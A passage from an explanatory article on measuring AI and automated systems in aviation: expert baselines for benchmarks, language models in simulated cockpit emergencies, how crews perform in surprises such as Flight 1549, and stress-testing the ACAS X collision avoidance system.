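But she is still only one person. Suppose five professionals answer every question, and their scores have a standard deviation of eight points. The average for professionals in general is then uncertain by about ten points either way. Adding more questions would hardly help, just as more images from the same forty landings add little to a test of a runway detector. With 25 people and the same spread, the uncertainty falls to about three points.

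A larger sample would not correct for who takes part. People who stop to take a quiz may be unusually confident of their knowledge, which would raise the figure. But visitors to an air traffic management show may know little about ground handling, the subject of half the benchmark, which would lower it.

The comparison also depends on which questions the professionals answered. The 31 models averaged 77% on airport ground operations but only 47% on US regulations. If the professionals' quiz was mostly about ground operations, we should compare their 95% with the models' scores on that topic, which are higher than the models' overall scores.

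Some decisions don't require an expert baseline. GPT-5.5 answered 52 of the 300 questions incorrectly, which is enough for an airline to conclude that someone should check what the model writes about ramp procedures.

### What a sound expert baseline needs

Researchers who study other AI risks have already worked on how to report such comparisons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A report that uses a human baseline should:

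- describe the people tested and how the testers recruited them;
- give their scores, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- explain how the testers elicited the participants' performance.

A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. STREAM covers only reporting, so an honest account of a poor baseline could satisfy it. McCaslin and colleagues also raise a related problem, citing a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues. Some developers claim that a model scores above the human average without saying how expert the humans were.

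The participants should be people who do the job in question, and there should be enough of them to show how much their performance varies. Experience alone isn't enough. In *Comparative Analysis of Human and Independent Large Language Model (LLM) Perspectives*, Course, La Coss and colleagues (2026) asked four aviation cybersecurity specialists, each with at least 20 years' experience, and about ten models to rank the ten most serious cyber threats to commercial aviation. The specialists put more weight than the models on threats specific to aviation, such as interference with navigation signals. But three of the four worked for manufacturers, so the difference may partly reflect how manufacturers see the problem. Course and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and want to include airlines, airports and regulators.

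Few people are expert in everything the Pre-Flight benchmark covers, so a human baseline would mean testing ground staff on ground operations and airline dispatchers on the US dispatch rules, then reporting each group's results separately.

People and models should also take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. (It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which suits a test of general ability but not one of aviation expertise.)

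Response format alone can change scores by more than the gap Pre-Flight is meant to measure. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to select every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a difference that the single-answer format had concealed. The two versions used slightly different questions, but the format probably accounts for most of the drop.

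The same paper shows why an expert baseline is useful. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The Pre-Flight models answered from memory, whereas ground staff can consult a manual at work. A test in which neither side has the manual compares memory, and giving it to both would bring the test closer to the job. Comparing an expert who has a manual with a model that doesn't would tell us little about either.

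Time and motivation affect people more than they affect software. Answering all 300 questions at a minute each would take five hours, and tired participants would make mistakes they wouldn't make at work. It would be better to give each person a random selection and score the models on the same selections. Paying for correct answers would encourage participants to try, and the report should state the payment and the time limit. The final comparison should give an interval that allows for variation between people as well as between questions.

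### Pilots and a small model on the same dilemmas

In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues presented the same six hypothetical scenarios to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and one language model, Phi-3-Mini. The model is small enough to run on a local computer, and the researchers had trained it further on Wikipedia, aviation texts and accident reports. A second small model, Zephyr-7B, rated the quality of Phi-3-Mini's answers.

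Three scenarios concerned flying, and a fourth concerned a rescue. The last two came from research on *prospect theory*, which holds that people tend to take risks when a choice is framed as a loss and avoid them when it is framed as a gain.

| The risky choice | Pilots who chose it | Lay people who chose it | Phi-3-Mini's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Risky |
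| Proceed despite a risk of serious failure | 0% | 31% | Risky |
| Fly on through a storm that could damage the aircraft | 0% | 47% | Risky |
| With 20 people rescued, try to save 30 more at a 50% risk of losing everyone | 0% | 18% | Risky |
| Gamble instead of accepting certain deaths | 100% | 65% | Risky |
| Gamble instead of saving some people for certain | 43% | 47% | Safe |

The clearest result is that none of the 36 pilots said they would fly through the storm, while about 17 of the 36 lay people said they would. By the rule of three, this is still consistent with up to about 8% of similar pilots choosing the risky option. The pilots were also answering a questionnaire, with time to think and knowledge of what training recommends, so their answers may not show what crews do when an emergency surprises them.

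The finding about AI rests on a single model. De Morais and colleagues say they will report the model's choices without statistical tests, but then report tests comparing it with the pilots, with p-values below 0.005 for the flying scenarios. A single answer can't produce a p-value that low. If only one of 37 respondents makes the risky choice, the probability that it is the model by chance is 1/37, or 0.027, and correcting for six scenarios can only raise it.

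De Morais and colleagues interpret the model's choices as utilitarian, or aimed at the best total outcome. This fits the rescue, where the gamble saves an average of 25 people instead of 20, but a small model could also have chosen an option because of its wording or its position in the list. The study describes no trials with the options reworded or reordered, which would help to separate these explanations. De Morais and colleagues also attribute the choices to the training data, the way the model represents hazards and the lack of explicit duties in its instructions, but they didn't vary any of these to see whether the choices changed.

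The study didn't test any larger or more recent models on the dilemmas, so it doesn't show that language models in general take risks. It does show that a model can choose the way people do in textbook problems about risk and still differ from every pilot on whether to fly into a storm. That is a good reason to test models on the decisions they would have to make.

### From answering questions to operating an aircraft

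*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 newer models a more demanding test. Each model worked in a simulated cockpit as the pilot monitoring, the crew member who watches the instruments and operates the systems while the other pilot flies. The models could read instruments and set switches. Each tried 73 emergency tasks three times, with the tasks based on the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. An attempt succeeded only if the model left every relevant control and system in the required state without breaking a safety rule along the way.

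The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and completed 53.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs.

The researchers also gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models scored between 74% and 89% on the questions but succeeded in 12% to 59% of their cockpit runs, and their ranking differed between the two tests. One version of Qwen3.5 did about as well on the questions as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it succeeded in 19% of its cockpit runs, compared with 46% for DeepSeek.

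One of several reasons for this difference is that small error rates add up over a long procedure. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each step right, and its errors were independent, it would complete a 14-step procedure correctly only 49% of the time. In practice errors are not independent, but a procedure still gives a model many more chances to fail than a single question does.

Models also skipped steps they could evidently carry out. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps they skipped in failed runs were ones they had completed in another attempt at the same task. A question that tests whether a model knows a step would not reveal this fault.

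A third reason is that generally sensible advice can be wrong for a particular aircraft. In the Piper engine fire, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers studied closed a flap that lets air through the burning engine's compartment to starve the fire, but the handbook says to open it.

Finally, each action in a cockpit changes the situation, which doesn't happen in a multiple-choice test. In one Cessna run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to put out an electrical fire but left the standby battery on, so the simulated fire kept burning. It checked the warning display five times, and the display showed an electrical fire each time. The model reasoned that the light might stay on until it reset something. Then it opened the cabin vents, restored the main power and ended the run.

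These results suggest that risk-taking explains only some of the models' failures. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in under 3% of its runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 0.5%. Across all 12 models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the most important outcomes but left something else undone. Some runs failed because the model was too cautious, for example by keeping electrical equipment off after a fire was out when the procedure called for turning it back on.

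Brooker and Hughes don't claim that Pre-Flight predicts conduct of this kind. They exclude safety-critical uses and say that a high score doesn't make a model fit for deployment. They recommend such testing as a necessary step before using models in aviation business operations. Even for those operations, a low score may not rule a model out, because a model that can consult the manual may do well at work it can't do from memory.

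AeroCopilotBench has no expert baseline, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 72.6% doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a pilot. The test was also harder than the real job in one way, because the models had to recall every procedure from memory. Under the Cessna handbook, pilots are expected to memorise only the immediate actions, which are printed in bold. A fair comparison would give the checklist to both models and pilots or to neither. It might show that pilots also sometimes leave the cabin heat off after an electrical fire.

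## How flight crews perform in rare emergencies

An expert baseline for cockpit emergencies is hard to establish. Pilots' performance depends on how much warning they get and how they trained for the emergency, so the same crew can look excellent in one test and poor in another.

### The glide back to LaGuardia

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the aircraft coasted up to about 3,060 feet before it began to descend. It landed on the Hudson River three minutes and 13 seconds later, and everyone survived.

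That April, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used Airbus's simulators in Toulouse to test whether the crew could have reached a runway. Pilots took over just before the bird strike, with the wind, weight, height and speed of the real flight, and tried to glide to LaGuardia or to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. Investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned towards an airport at once and landed successfully.

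| Runway | Valid runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 8 |

These pilots had a full briefing and knew what was about to happen. The real crew had to notice the loss of thrust, work out how bad it was and decide where to go. To allow for this, the investigators tried one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and the attempt failed.

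A single failed run is weak evidence, because even if pilots could make the runway nine times in ten after a 35-second delay, one attempt would still have a 10% chance of failing. The flight data are stronger evidence. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, Flight 1549 lost about 1,410 feet but gained 25 knots, which a pilot could convert back into roughly 440 feet. The net loss was therefore nearly 1,000 feet. At that rate, a plane loses about 850 feet in 35 seconds, more than a quarter of the height available for the glide.

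Airbus told investigators that returning to runway 13 was technically feasible but that the river seemed the most appropriate decision, according to MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010). The NTSB also supported the captain's decision to ditch, in a conclusion the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. Even the pilots who knew what was coming missed the runway in nearly half their attempts, and a real aircraft that fell short would have come down in a crowded city. The captain's choice would have counted as a failure in a test that scored only runway landings as successes.

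The investigators also tested the ditching in a simulator. The structural standard for ditching assumed that the aircraft would meet the water on a path about 0.5 degrees below horizontal. In 11 of 12 valid runs, the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot did better, by approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed drop. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees, within the range of the briefed pilots. A human standard based on the certification figure would therefore be one that qualified pilots seldom meet.

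### The same emergency with and without warning

Casner, Geven and Williams measured the effect of surprise directly in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The Toulouse trials were not an experiment on surprise, and one delayed run can't measure its effect. The 2013 study put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them three events that airlines practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met the events both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable form.

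The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in their familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the events were unexpected. Differences in skill between pilots can't explain this, because the same pilots faced both versions. The researchers' explanation is that pilots who know what is coming get to practise carrying out a response, but get little practice in recognising the problem and choosing the response. Because responses to unexpected events vary more, a tester also needs more pilots to get an equally precise baseline.

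*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pilots had more trouble following the stall recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they anticipated it. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle", because a surprised pilot first has to make sense of what is happening. She added that it wasn't yet clear how best to train for this.

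The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that startled pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) cites recent accidents in which pilots responded inappropriately to a sudden crisis or didn't respond in time.

Training also changes the expert baseline, sometimes in ways that a routine check would miss. Landman (2018) compared pilots who had trained on unpredictable, varied scenarios with pilots who had trained on predictable ones. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, but the pilots with varied training coped better with an unexpected situation.

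In a later experiment by Landman (2023), some pilots practised by flying into a stall themselves, while others took over a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it restarted. In a surprise test afterwards, the pilots who had flown into the stall themselves lowered the nose less aggressively and felt more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

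Casner (2014) found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots who rely on automation retain their instrument scanning and aircraft handling skills reasonably well. How well they retain the mental skills manual flying requires may depend on how actively they supervise the automation.

A single pilot has several baselines, and the right one depends on what the system is for. If software is meant to replace the pilot, its developers should compare it with a pilot whose only warning comes from the aircraft's instruments and the view outside. If it is meant to detect the failure and alert the pilot, they should also test pilots with the alert. The alert may prevent some of the poor performance seen when pilots are surprised, even if the software never flies the aircraft.

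### What accident records leave out

Taking the human baseline from accident records would be simpler, since they cover real emergencies that surprised the crew. Various analyses link human error to up to 80% of aviation accidents. Uber used this kind of evidence in its 2016 plans for air taxis, which identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible.

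But the 80% figure is a share of accidents, so it would be the same whether crews had saved ten flights or ten thousand for every one they lost. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA assessment, compares this problem to one that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Engineers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald realised that they should protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there hadn't come back. Accident investigators have the opposite gap, because they study the aircraft that were lost and seldom hear about those that survived.

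Observations of crews on ordinary flights led a joint government and industry working group to find that crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) combines this with the estimate that human error is involved in 80% of accidents and with ten years of accident data for jets worldwide. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, gives the result as about 157,000 pilot interventions for every accident involving human error.

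About one flight in 629,000 ends in an accident. If human error plays a part in 80% of accidents, one flight in 786,000 ends in an accident involving human error. Crews handle malfunctions on a fifth of flights, or about 157,000 flights for every such accident.

This ratio doesn't compare accidents prevented with accidents caused. Most malfunctions would not have destroyed the aircraft, and automation could have handled some of them. If one intervention in a thousand prevented an accident, crews would have saved 157 flights for each accident involving human error. At one in a million, they would have saved about one flight for every six such accidents. The accidents crews prevent outnumber those involving human error if more than one intervention in 157,000 prevents an accident that nothing else would have prevented. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it. In 2019 slides, Holbrook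 called the comparison a thought experiment.

The estimate also leaves out crews' responses to weather, traffic and other people's mistakes, which makes the crews' contribution look smaller. It treats every accident involving human error as one that crews caused, though many had several causes.

In a joint NASA and FAA experiment, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, researchers tried to measure that contribution directly. According to its summary, little or no quantitative data exist on how many accidents crews avert. The researchers varied the size of the crew in a high-fidelity Boeing 737 simulator. This design can show what a second pilot adds in a particular failure, but not what would happen with no pilot, because the aircraft still needs one to fly it.

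*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), an FAA-sponsored study published by the US Department of Transportation, reviewed 92 publications and then analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. One was United Airlines Flight 232, whose tail engine broke apart in flight in 1989. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew, helped by an instructor pilot travelling as a passenger, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

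The 14 cases show how crews save flights, for example by adapting a checklist that doesn't quite fit or inventing a method by trial and error. Sarter and colleagues selected the cases for their successful outcomes, so the sample, like one made up only of crashes, can't show how often crews succeed.

A better estimate would need data from ordinary flights. Holbrook and colleagues searched flight recordings for early corrections, such as a crew slowing down in time to avoid passing 1,000 feet too fast. They also cite a survey in which observers record what controllers at NATS do to prevent problems. Such data are hard to interpret without asking people why they acted. In an earlier analysis of more than ten million US arrivals, only 12.4% fully followed the published path and heights, but a flight track alone doesn't show whether a crew was avoiding a storm or being careless.

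### Emergencies that crews create

People who favour more automation can reply that a crew shouldn't get full credit for escaping trouble it helped cause. Sallee and Gibbons (1998) led an industry study of accidents and incidents in which pilots mishandled a fairly harmless malfunction in one engine. The study followed a 1994 crash near Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, that killed 15 people. An ignition light came on during the approach, and the captain wrongly concluded that an engine had failed. According to the investigators, he then failed to follow the procedures for engine failure or stall recovery.

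Sometimes the same crew both makes mistakes and saves the aircraft. Sarter and colleagues count Air Transat Flight 236 as a rescue because it glided to a safe landing in the Azores after running out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001. Portuguese investigators found that the crew had not recognised a fuel leak and had sent fuel from the intact side of the aircraft to the leaking side.

Automation also prevents accidents that never enter the record, for example by warning pilots about nearby aircraft. It may also have prevented a stall on Flight 1549. From 150 feet down to the water, the plane's computers limited how far the captain could raise the nose, to prevent a stall. He held his stick fully back for the last two seconds, and the computers reduced the effect of his commands. The same limit may have made the touchdown steeper. Because the pilots and the computers both contributed to the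 landing, it would be misleading to use it as a baseline for pilots alone.

This objection can change the conclusion. Suppose that over a set of flights, faults and weather cause 100 emergencies and crews' own mistakes cause another 20. If crews recover from 90% of the 120, 12 end in accidents. An automated system that made no such mistakes would face only the first 100. It could recover from 88% of those, a slightly lower rate than the crews', and have the same number of accidents.

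But automation also causes emergencies. In 2008, faulty sensor data and a software flaw made the computers on Qantas Flight 72, another of the 14 cases, pitch the aircraft sharply downwards. If the automated system in the example also caused 20 emergencies, it would again need to recover from 90% of the total to match the crews. A test made up only of emergencies doesn't measure how many the crews or the software would have caused, so testers also need long runs of ordinary flying for both.

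### A fair test in the simulator

Testers who compare pilots and software in emergencies should give both the same information. A simulator's data show exactly which part has failed, and a developer could easily pass that on to the software. On Flight 1549, the left engine's fan was still turning at 35% of its rated speed and the right engine's at 15%, and the crew had to infer from their instruments how little thrust remained. The software should have to make the same inference.

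Neither the pilots nor the software's developers should know in advance which failures a test will include. For pilots, this means hiding the failure in an otherwise ordinary flight, although people in a simulator still expect something to go wrong. Software doesn't get startled, and a test should preserve that advantage. But developers who know which failures are in the test can train the software on all of them, so the test should use failures held out from training.

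Measuring how pilots handle surprise takes many pilots, because a pilot who has met one hidden failure will be looking for the next. If each pilot provides one surprise trial, then by the rule of three, 60 pilots must all succeed to support a failure rate below 5% in just one type of emergency, and 300 must all succeed to support a rate below 1%. Testers can reset the software and run it thousands of times, so most of the uncertainty in comparing it with pilots will come from the pilot results.

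The clock should start when the failure occurs and keep running while the software computes, just as it does while a crew thinks. Otherwise the test leaves out decision time, as it did for the Toulouse pilots who turned at once. If the software then landed in 12 of 15 runs, it would beat their eight landings, but the result would not show how it would have done on the real flight.

Finally, some of the test emergencies should have no procedure. Sarter and colleagues expect that pilots will remain necessary for unexpected behaviour from flawed software, problems that nobody anticipated, hidden faults that cause major structural damage, and failures that set off an overwhelming number of alerts. A test that marks every action against a handbook can't give credit for handling these emergencies.

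Grading a test only on whether the aircraft lands safely may not work. After Flight 232 crashed at Sioux City, other DC-10 pilots tried to fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator and could not control its pitch precisely. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed it successfully on a runway. The crew and every pilot who tried the simulator would therefore fail such a test. Testers could instead estimate how many people would survive each attempt and ask experienced pilots to judge the decisions made during it.

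## Searching for rare failures in the ACAS X collision avoidance system

Before ACAS X could replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners already carry, its developers put it through millions of simulated encounters.

Both systems are a last safeguard when controllers and crews have failed to keep two aircraft apart. They track nearby aircraft through transponders, which are radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and height. They give two kinds of warning. A *traffic advisory* alerts the pilots to another aircraft. A *resolution advisory* tells them to climb, descend, level off or keep their current rate of climb or descent, and typically comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

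Testers had to compare the two systems in simulation because accidents are too rare to wait for. Katz and colleagues put the collision rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's traffic.

### Written rules and calculated costs

TCAS follows rules that experts wrote. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at constant speed. If they would soon pass too close, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning after five seconds to allow for the pilot's reaction, and picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. Many other rules handle uncertain tracks and determine when to strengthen or reverse an advisory. Changing a rule can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are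 hard to predict.

ACAS X instead looks up its advice in a large table. Each entry gives the expected cost of one advisory in one situation, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost. For vertical advisories, a situation consists of the difference in height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the advisory already in force.

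A computer calculates these costs by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment, a collision carries a large penalty and a miss carries none. One step earlier, the computer takes each possible advisory, predicts where the aircraft might be a step later, and averages the costs of those outcomes, weighted by probability. It adds smaller penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, then moves back another step.

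Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. If the chance of a collision without an alert is 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system stays silent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 and an alert would reduce it to 1 in 50,000, the expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 1.2 with one, so the system alerts. The designers can therefore trade safety against nuisance alerts by changing the penalties and recalculating the table.

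The sensors can't determine the situation exactly, so ACAS X considers several possible situations and weights their penalties by probability. The resulting advice can look odd. When neither a climb nor a descent could prevent a collision, issuing no advice has the lowest penalty. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height but still some way apart, it can be better to wait until it is clearer which will be higher.

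ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, chooses advisories using a table of costs, not a neural network trained on examples. Its validation still matters for learned systems because engineers can't predict its behaviour by reading the table, any more than they could by reading a neural network's weights, and have to run the system instead. If each of the three vertical quantities had 30 possible values, the time had 40 and the previous advisory had 10, a table covering ten advisories would contain about 108 million costs.

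*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of ACAS X prototypes during the system's development. The incumbent system, TCAS, was a convenient baseline because, as the paper notes, its inputs and outputs are identical to those of ACAS X, so testers could swap one for the other in the same simulated encounter. TCAS was also a demanding baseline, since in earlier simulations it cut the estimated risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carried it, and about 62 if both did and both crews responded.

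### Simulated encounters from recorded flights

The simulated aircraft have to behave like real ones. Before the development of ACAS X, engineers updated their encounter models using nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. They found the close encounters in these tracks and fitted probability distributions to the variables that described them.

The engineers used *Bayesian networks*, which specify how variables depend on one another. Higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing height and speed independently would produce many unrealistic flights. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates each moment of flight from the one before. For aircraft in contact with air traffic control, the model generates both flight paths together, because a controller's intervention often links them.

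The simulations count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of actual collisions, which lets them treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a collision. A common measure of a system's benefit is its *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. If TCAS reduces NMACs as much as it reduces collisions, its ratio is about 0.125 with one aircraft equipped and 0.016 with both. These probabilities are per close encounter, so calculating a rate per flight hour requires multiplying them by how often such encounters happen.

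### Making rare events common enough to count

Suppose an NMAC has a probability p of one in a million per encounter, and a tester simulates n encounters drawn at random. The expected number of NMACs is np, and chance varies the count by about √(np) either way. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

√(np) / np = 1/√(np)

For a relative error of 10%, np must be 100, which takes 100 million simulated encounters.

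Importance sampling reduces this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than the original model would. To correct for that, the tester weights each NMAC by the probability of that encounter under the original model divided by its probability under the biased sampler. If the biased sampler produces an NMAC once in a hundred runs, and all NMACs have equal weight, that weight is 1/10,000. About 10,000 runs then produce 100 NMACs. Multiplying their share of the runs (1/100) by the weight gives the correct answer of one in a million, again with a relative error of about 10%.

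Equal weights are the ideal case, and a poorly chosen sampler can be badly misleading. Suppose that half of the real risk comes from steep climbs, but the biased sampler produces an NMAC in a steep climb only once in 100,000 runs. A tester who makes 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no such NMAC. The estimate will then be about half the true risk, with an apparent error of only 10%. If one does occur, its large weight will raise the estimate to more than five times the true risk.

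The *cross-entropy method* uses the results of each round of sampling to make the next more efficient. This helps when the early rounds include every important kind of failure, but it does little to keep the search from missing a kind that hasn't yet appeared.

### How ACAS Xa compared with TCAS

Lee and colleagues report results from three sets of simulated encounters. The first came from the encounter model built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

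| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

Chance can't explain these differences. If every encounter in SAVAL, the set with the smallest reduction, had equal weight, the two probabilities would correspond to about 32,800 NMACs with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS Xa. The size of the benefit depends much more on which encounters the testers choose than on chance. With TCAS, NMACs are about 90 to 190 times as common in SA01 as in the other two sets, so the 54% reduction in SA01 doesn't predict the reduction in ordinary traffic.

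ACAS Xa improved safety while alerting less often than TCAS. In another set of 293,101 simulated encounters, alerts fell from 252,656 with TCAS to 121,267 with ACAS Xa. Reversals, in which the system tells a pilot to go one way and then the other, fell from 1,029 to 556.

### A search that works against the system

These averages measure only how often NMACs happen. To look for the causes, Lee and colleagues used *adaptive stress testing*, in which a search algorithm controls the system's surroundings and learns to make the system fail.

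The algorithm's actions are *disturbances*, meaning anything random in those surroundings, such as wind, sensor errors or another pilot's decision to turn. In the ACAS X tests, only the pilots' manoeuvres were random. The algorithm could influence how pilots turned and changed speed throughout, but it could influence how they climbed and descended only until they responded to a resolution advisory. After that, they followed the advisory's vertical instructions.

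Almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough, so the search looks for the most likely failure. Its score has three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
- at the end, a fixed reward if an NMAC occurred;
- if none occurred, a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, the smallest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to an NMAC has the highest score. The following example has three disturbances per path and a fixed reward of zero.

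| Path | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Result | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | −5.3 | NMAC | −5.3 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | −8.3 | NMAC | −8.3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | Miss by 300 feet | −302.1 |
| D | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | Miss by 2,000 feet | −2,002.1 |

Path A ranks first because it is 20 times as likely as B. Neither C nor D is a failure, but C's better score helps steer the search toward one.

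The researchers had ACAS X only as compiled software, so they couldn't see its internal state or save it to resume later. Instead, they controlled the random *seeds*, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the search can return to any point in an encounter by replaying the seeds that led there.

It chooses among seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of the sequences it has tried:

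1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the search follows promising seeds through the tree.
2. When it reaches a point that isn't yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It simulates the rest of the encounter with random seeds.
4. It uses the final score to update the average score of every seed along the path, then starts again.

At each point, the search follows the existing seed with the highest value of

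average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried that seed, and c sets how strongly it favours seeds it has seldom tried. Lee and colleagues used c = 100. If one seed has an average score of −400 after 50 tries and another has −500 after two, the values are about −372 and −359. The search therefore tries the second seed again, because two tries are too few to dismiss it. It also adds new seeds gradually, up to about 25 at a point it has visited 100 times, so that it revisits old ones often enough to judge them.

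### What the searches found

The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model and simulated 2,000 versions of each. They found an NMAC in 18 of the 100 encounters. This is not a failure rate, because each search steered towards failure and kept its highest-scoring path. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, tree search found more NMACs the longer it ran, while plain random simulation found none.

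Several NMACs depended on bad timing. In one, a crew received an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the crew responded. Their aircraft was now below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS Xa reversed the instruction, but by the time the pilot responded, it was too late.

Other failures involved sharp turns, fast climbs or descents, and sudden manoeuvres towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Sometimes a pilot moved against the advisory for a few seconds before complying, though ACAS Xa resolved most of these cases. The NMACs usually had more than one cause. In the example with the late reversal, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time.

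With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 25 of 100 starting encounters. Some exposed a coordination problem. The systems on each pair of aircraft exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way. Usually, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were instructed to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it.

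A search can find failures, but it can't prove that there are none. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near mid-air collision (NMAC), the researchers couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. When a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the rule doesn't apply here because the search's runs aren't a random sample.

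Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure is still useful as a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This bound applies to each failure separately, so the total risk can be much higher. If the most likely path to failure has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the total risk is about a thousand times that of the most likely path. The search may also have missed the most likely path, because, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge, it can settle on a local optimum, where small changes make the score worse but a very different path would be better.

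The likelihoods also depend on the encounter model. Lee and colleagues point out that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because it leaves out the traffic advisories that would have warned the pilots. For the three-aircraft encounters, the researchers placed the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at its centre, with speeds and heights drawn from fixed ranges, instead of starting from recorded traffic. The coordination problem is real, but these searches can't show how often it would happen.

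### Cases where only the new system fails

A replacement for TCAS can be safer on average and still introduce new dangers. Lee and colleagues looked for these dangers by running two simulators side by side with the same random seeds, one using ACAS Xa and the other TCAS. The two encounters can differ only after the systems give different advice.

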